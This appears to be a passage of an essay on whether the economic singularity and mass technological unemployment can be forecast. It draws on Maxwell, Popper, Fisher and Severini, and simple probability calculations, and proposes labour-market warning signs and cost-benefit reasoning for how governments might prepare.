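David Wood, whom Hanson and Chace appointed to judge their bet, answers the objection in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* He accepts that the outcomes of a singularity are practically impossible to foresee, but argues that some predictions are still possible. He gives the example of a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but it will clearly be devastating when it does. One could also predict an anguished public debate afterwards without knowing what laws would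 result. Wood thinks people can likewise foresee the kind of consequence a singularity would have without knowing its timing or details.

The analogy depends on physicists knowing what a nuclear bomb does, whatever sets it off, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence. Wood himself insists that the outcome could be very good or very bad, so his reply supports a forecast of enormous change but not of abundance or ruin. An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict losing, because the amateur knows the grandmaster wants to win, whereas we don't know what a superintelligence would want.

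Chace has a better reply for the economic singularity. Machines could do every job more cheaply than people without being beyond human understanding. However clever they are, people will still need food, land will still be scarce, and someone with no wages, savings or state support won't be able to pay rent. These facts are enough to predict that distributing income will be a serious problem, though not how governments will solve it. But the reply works only until superintelligence arrives. Chace expects that to take just a few years, so any longer forecast of his jobless economy must also account for the changes superintelligence brings.

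### Maxwell's singular points

Wood also draws on a much older use of the word. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell discussed "singular points" in an 1873 talk at Cambridge, which survives as the *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*. He called a system unstable if a tiny change now can make a large difference within a finite time. Nobody can reliably predict such a system, because nobody can measure the present perfectly. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting".

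If the error in a forecast doubles every year, an error of 1% today grows to 64% in six years. At that rate, measuring the present twice as accurately extends the forecast by only one year, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends it by about ten. Better data help, but further improvements soon stop being worth the effort.

Wood concludes that people must act before a singularity is beyond their control. But Maxwell limited his own argument, saying that singular points are isolated and make up a negligible part of ordinary life, so prediction often works, especially for crowds.

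The arrival of machines that are cheaper than workers seems more predictable, like the behaviour of a crowd, because many laboratories are working on them and if one fails, another may succeed soon afterwards. Who controls the machines seems to depend more on what Maxwell called singular points. A close election or a single court ruling could decide whether a government taxes the AI companies, takes them over or leaves them alone, and the decision might be hard to reverse. If so, the end of paid work is easier to forecast than its aftermath, which is the most reassuring part of Chace's scenario and also the least reliable.

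Maxwell added that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of singular states when they occur. A small effort can therefore change the most when forecasts are least reliable.

### Popper's argument about knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had shown by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, sets out the argument in five steps:

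1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no science of history that makes predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism, which aims at such a science, therefore fails.

By "historicism" Popper meant the belief that social science should predict history by discovering its underlying laws, rhythms or trends. He dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of fascist and communist belief in historical destiny, but Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also fits his description. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest wonders what futurists like Kurzweil would make of the second step in Popper's argument.

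The whole argument depends on that step. Popper's informal reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a longer proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because by the time it had worked out the prediction, it would already have the result. Popper extended this to whole societies of predictors, so it would also apply to a civilisation of superintelligent machines.

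Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the informal version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. It compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will fail some exam questions because nobody can know answers they don't know. Just as the professor hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions, Popper hasn't proved that the future holds discoveries nobody can foresee, though the article considers such discoveries very likely.

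The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) raised a different objection in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, his review of the book. He found the argument inconclusive because history also shapes the growth of knowledge. If he is right, someone who knows how much money and talent will go into a field might be able to predict how fast it will advance, though not what its researchers will discover.

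Most forecasts about AI concern what machines will be able to do, not the ideas that will make it possible. Someone can predict that machines will do most legal work by 2035 without knowing how they will do it. Mises Wire mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. For decades, chip companies likewise used Moore's law to plan for chips that no one had designed yet.

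Popper's argument still applies where an ability depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. In 2026 Chace listed three ways AI might acquire the common sense he thinks it lacks. Developers might get it by adding computing power and data, which they already know how to do, so Popper's argument hardly affects that forecast. AI might instead learn it by interacting with the real world and simulations, a method that exists but remains unproven. Or common sense might require a third breakthrough, comparable to deep learning in 2012 and, in 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

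If AI needs a third breakthrough, we can't use trends to predict when it will come. Wood notes that neural networks moved from the fringe of AI to its centre after 2012. He adds that general intelligence might be a dozen conceptual advances away, or a single advance might solve all the problems that now look separate.

A forecaster can still estimate how often breakthroughs happen. If they come at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 63%. If they come once every thirty years, the chance is about 28%. Two past breakthroughs are too few to tell which rate is right, and the next one might have nothing to do with common sense. Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasts of ability, but it is a good reason for them to give a wide range of dates.

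Popper also accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers could predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. He also warned against confusing laws with trends, since a trend can end when the conditions behind it change, as von Foerster's population curve did. Korinek and Suh's finding that wages fall if automation outpaces investment is a conditional prediction, so his criticism does not apply to it.

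Chace's claim that machines will "inevitably" outperform people is also conditional. Its two exceptions, a halt to improvement and a "silicon ceiling", cover almost every way it could be false. Anything that keeps improving without a ceiling must eventually pass the human level, so "inevitably" adds very little, and Chace still has to show that neither exception will apply.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

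The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society rests on different interpretations of the history of technology, not on facts about AI systems. They divide the participants into transformationalists and skeptics, each with a strong and a weak version. Strong transformationalists consider radical change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also make long-range forecasts but use different curves. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

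Everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions that Fisher and Severini think science cannot settle:

- Is intelligence possible without biology, and could people recognise it?
- How far back and how far ahead should forecasters look?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that slow them down? If they do, the result is a singularity. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates, and if the two keep pace, progress stays roughly steady.

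Their strongest evidence is that people held the transformationalist view long before computers existed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini also suspect that expert surveys present the same view in a more respectable form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys instead, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. These attendees were probably more likely than other researchers to take the singularity seriously.

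The choice of comparison can matter more than any measurement. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a short record, shows this. If something has happened in s out of n cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

| What to compare AI with | Record | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about machines ending work (the Luddites, the 1930s, the 1960s) | Right in 0 of 3 cases | 20% |
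| Workers whom machines could replace at nearly every task (horses) | Lost their jobs in 1 of 1 case | 67% |
| Centuries in which economic growth jumped to a new mode | 2 of 20,000 | 0.015% |

The last row concerns explosive growth, not the end of paid work, but people use it to argue about the same technology. None of these estimates deserves much trust, because they range from negligible to likely before anyone considers what AI systems can do.

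Facts about AI systems can, however, help people choose the right comparison. Whether AI will replace people the way tractors replaced horses depends on how much paid work it can do and how quickly it learns new tasks, and researchers can measure both. Fisher and Severini's first question, whether a machine is truly intelligent, matters little to an employer, who needs to know whether it does the work and what it costs. Economists can check whether innovation outpaced bottlenecks over a given decade, although that wouldn't settle what happens in the next one.

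Measurements won't settle every disagreement, though. The economists surveyed about growth and jobs disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. We would expect this if Fisher and Severini are at least partly right.

They also point out that believing in AGI can help bring it about, because governments and companies that consider it inevitable will race to build it first. A forecast of AGI can therefore change the outcome, either by attracting the investment needed to build it or by frightening governments into delaying it.

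### Why calm figures prove so little

Chace agrees with his critics that no data yet support the prediction of mass technological unemployment. He said in 2026 that this is because the transition hasn't started, and pointed out that there were no data about international air travel in 1908 either.

Econlib's *Technological Unemployment* proposes testing the worry that machines take jobs by graphing the level of technology since 1948 and comparing it with American unemployment over the same years. Technology has risen throughout, while unemployment has gone up and down with no matching trend. This is good evidence against the idea that each advance in technology adds to unemployment, but the avalanche claim also predicts decades of low unemployment before the collapse.

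Suppose someone starts by giving equal chances to an avalanche, gradual displacement and ordinary technological change. They think low unemployment in 2026 was 95% likely under either an avalanche or ordinary change, but only 30% likely under gradual displacement. After seeing low unemployment, they should give 43% to an avalanche, 43% to ordinary change and 14% to gradual displacement. An avalanche becomes more likely than before only because low unemployment is evidence against gradual displacement.

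With a deadline, each year without an avalanche would be evidence against one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an avalanche will start by the end of 2040, with each of the 14 years from 2027 equally likely. If it hasn't started by the end of 2033, they should lower their estimate to 33%. If it still hasn't started by the end of 2038, they should lower it to 12.5%.

Chace's recent dates are too vague to serve as a deadline, although the three decades in his 2015 forecast end in September 2045. The fictional Citrini memo is far easier to check. According to Fortune (2026), it puts American unemployment at 10.2% in 2028 and has the S&P 500 share index falling 38% from its peak. The memo is a scenario rather than a forecast, but readers can compare its figures with the real ones in less than two years.

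A theory can be worth taking seriously even if it is hard to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's example of Neptune, which astronomers found where Newton's theory predicted it would be. Lakatos argued that if they hadn't found it, they would have blamed the Earth's atmosphere or an unseen belt of asteroids, not the theory. Chace can similarly blame human inertia or missing common sense whenever a predicted date passes. But Newton's theory had also made many successful predictions. The avalanche claim includes a prediction that people will change jobs "faster and faster" in the years before the collapse, and so far Americans have been changing jobs less.

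### Three warning signs

Chace has asked whether any metric could improve forecasts of the date. A metric could also test his claims, but only if people agreed in advance which readings would count against them. The thresholds below are judgements. The first two test whether machines will do every paid task more cheaply by 2040, and the third tests whether employment will hold up until they do.

| Measure | Reading that would count against Chace | At the end of |
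|---|---|---|
| Share of paid tasks that people still do more cheaply | More than half | 2035 |
| Labour's share of national income | Less than five percentage points below its 2026 level | 2038 |
| Time that displaced workers take to find new work | At least half as long again as in 2026, without a recession | 2032 |

Nobody measures the share of paid tasks that people still do more cheaply than machines, but statisticians could measure it much as they measure consumer prices. They could choose 1,000 tasks from across every kind of occupation, weight them by how much employers spend on them, and compare the cost of using a person and a machine each year. The machine's cost would have to include checking its work and correcting its mistakes. Suppose people are cheaper at 90% of tasks now and the share has to fall to 1% by the end of 2040. It could fall by the same percentage every year, or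 it could follow an S-curve, falling slowly at first and then faster before levelling off.

| End of year | Constant percentage fall | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90% | 90% |
| 2030 | 25% | 56% |
| 2035 | 5% | 10% |
| 2040 | 1% | 1% |

If people were still cheaper at half of all tasks at the end of 2035, that share would have to shrink by 54% a year to reach 1% on time. Chace could reply that a breakthrough in giving AI common sense would make the share fall that fast. It might for office jobs, but it wouldn't immediately put robots in every kitchen and on every building site.

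The statisticians should also record why people remain cheaper at each task. If automating almost all the remaining tasks required the same missing ability, an avalanche would be plausible. If different tasks required different changes, such as better robot hands, a new law or more reliable software, these obstacles would be unlikely to disappear together. That finding could count against the avalanche claim as early as 2030.

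Governments already publish labour's share of national income. In Korinek and Suh's example, it falls from 91% to 14% as machines go from doing 80% of tasks to 90%. On the two paths above, this would happen between 2031 and early 2036. More capital per worker would delay the fall, so the table allows until 2038. The date could still be met after a breakthrough in 2039, but factories would have only a year to build the robots.

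A fall in labour's share of income would be weaker evidence for Chace than no fall would be against him, because a fall can have other causes. Companies with little competition can raise profits at the expense of wages, and Nordhaus found that capital's share was already rising slowly before language models existed. Labour's share includes the salaries of a few very well-paid people, so statisticians should also watch the typical worker's pay.

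Under Chace's avalanche claim, displaced workers should keep finding work about as quickly as they do now until the collapse begins. If finding work took them 50% longer by 2032, without a recession to explain it, that would suggest the gradual displacement he rejects, though he could still be right that paid work will end. The figures should include people who stop looking and what the others earn in their new jobs. Otherwise, the labour market would look healthier than it is when a laid-off accountant gives up looking or takes a badly paid job within a week.

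Unchanged job-search times would fit both an avalanche and ordinary change. The number of people changing jobs could help distinguish the two, but the warning might be short. In Chace's 2033 story, job descriptions change much faster in the last two years before the agents arrive. If the agents were due in 2040, a similar speed-up might not be noticeable until about 2038.

None of these readings could refute the claim that machines will do all paid work eventually, because that claim has no date.

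### Whether preparation needs a date

Chace says no one knows when the economic singularity will arrive, but he thinks governments should prepare for it now. He argues that governments reacted quickly to Covid partly because earlier pandemics had given them a rough blueprint, and that they have none for the end of paid work. Wood advises preparing for superintelligence to arrive earlier than any median estimate. A government that aimed to be ready by the median date would have an even chance of being late.

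Governments can decide when to start preparing without knowing when the change will come, if they know how long preparation takes and how much warning they will get. On the constant path above, labour's share of income would collapse in about two years. If a government needed five years to agree on a tax on the owners of machines and start collecting it, and waited for the collapse to begin, people would be without support for about three years.

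The decision also depends on cost. Let C be the yearly cost of being prepared, L the loss that preparation would prevent, and p the chance that the event happens in a given year. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × L > C

Suppose it costs $1 billion a year to maintain a system that could start paying every American immediately. Without it, payments of $1,000 a month would begin three months late, so the country's 342 million residents would miss about $1 trillion in payments. The system would then be worth its cost if the chance of needing it were more than about 0.1% a year. Even someone who considers Chace's scenario very unlikely might think the chance is higher than that.

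The date matters much more for a policy of paying everyone $12,000 a year from now on than for the payment system. The payments would cost $4.1 trillion a year. That money would go back to residents, so it would not all be a loss, but the higher taxes would discourage some work and investment every year. If a government started the payments in 2027 to prepare for an event in 2045, the economy would lose that work and investment for eighteen years.

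Planning too early can also produce the wrong plan. *The Triple Revolution* called for a guaranteed income just before unemployment fell. Because nobody can know the future, Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, watches for unintended effects and corrects its mistakes. A government could test a public wealth fund or a new payment system this way. But such trials take time, and a collapse lasting a few months would leave none, so governments would have to run them beforehand.

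The same calculation could justify preparing for almost anything. An asteroid strike, a severe solar storm and a war between major powers could each cost more than a trillion dollars. However small p is, the formula can justify preparing if L is made large enough, for example by counting every future generation that extinction would prevent. It can even justify opposite policies, such as training more nurses in case an ageing population needs them and fewer in case robots replace them.

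Preparing for a large possible loss is therefore justified only if there is also some evidence of how likely it is. For the economic singularity, there is at least a worked-out mechanism and the precedent of horses, which engines replaced. Governments should start with measures that would be useful even if the event never happened, such as a fast payment system, which would help in the next recession or pandemic.

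Governments should also consider whether preparing for the singularity makes it more likely. If they prepare by joining the race Fisher and Severini describe, they may bring the singularity forward and have less time to get ready.
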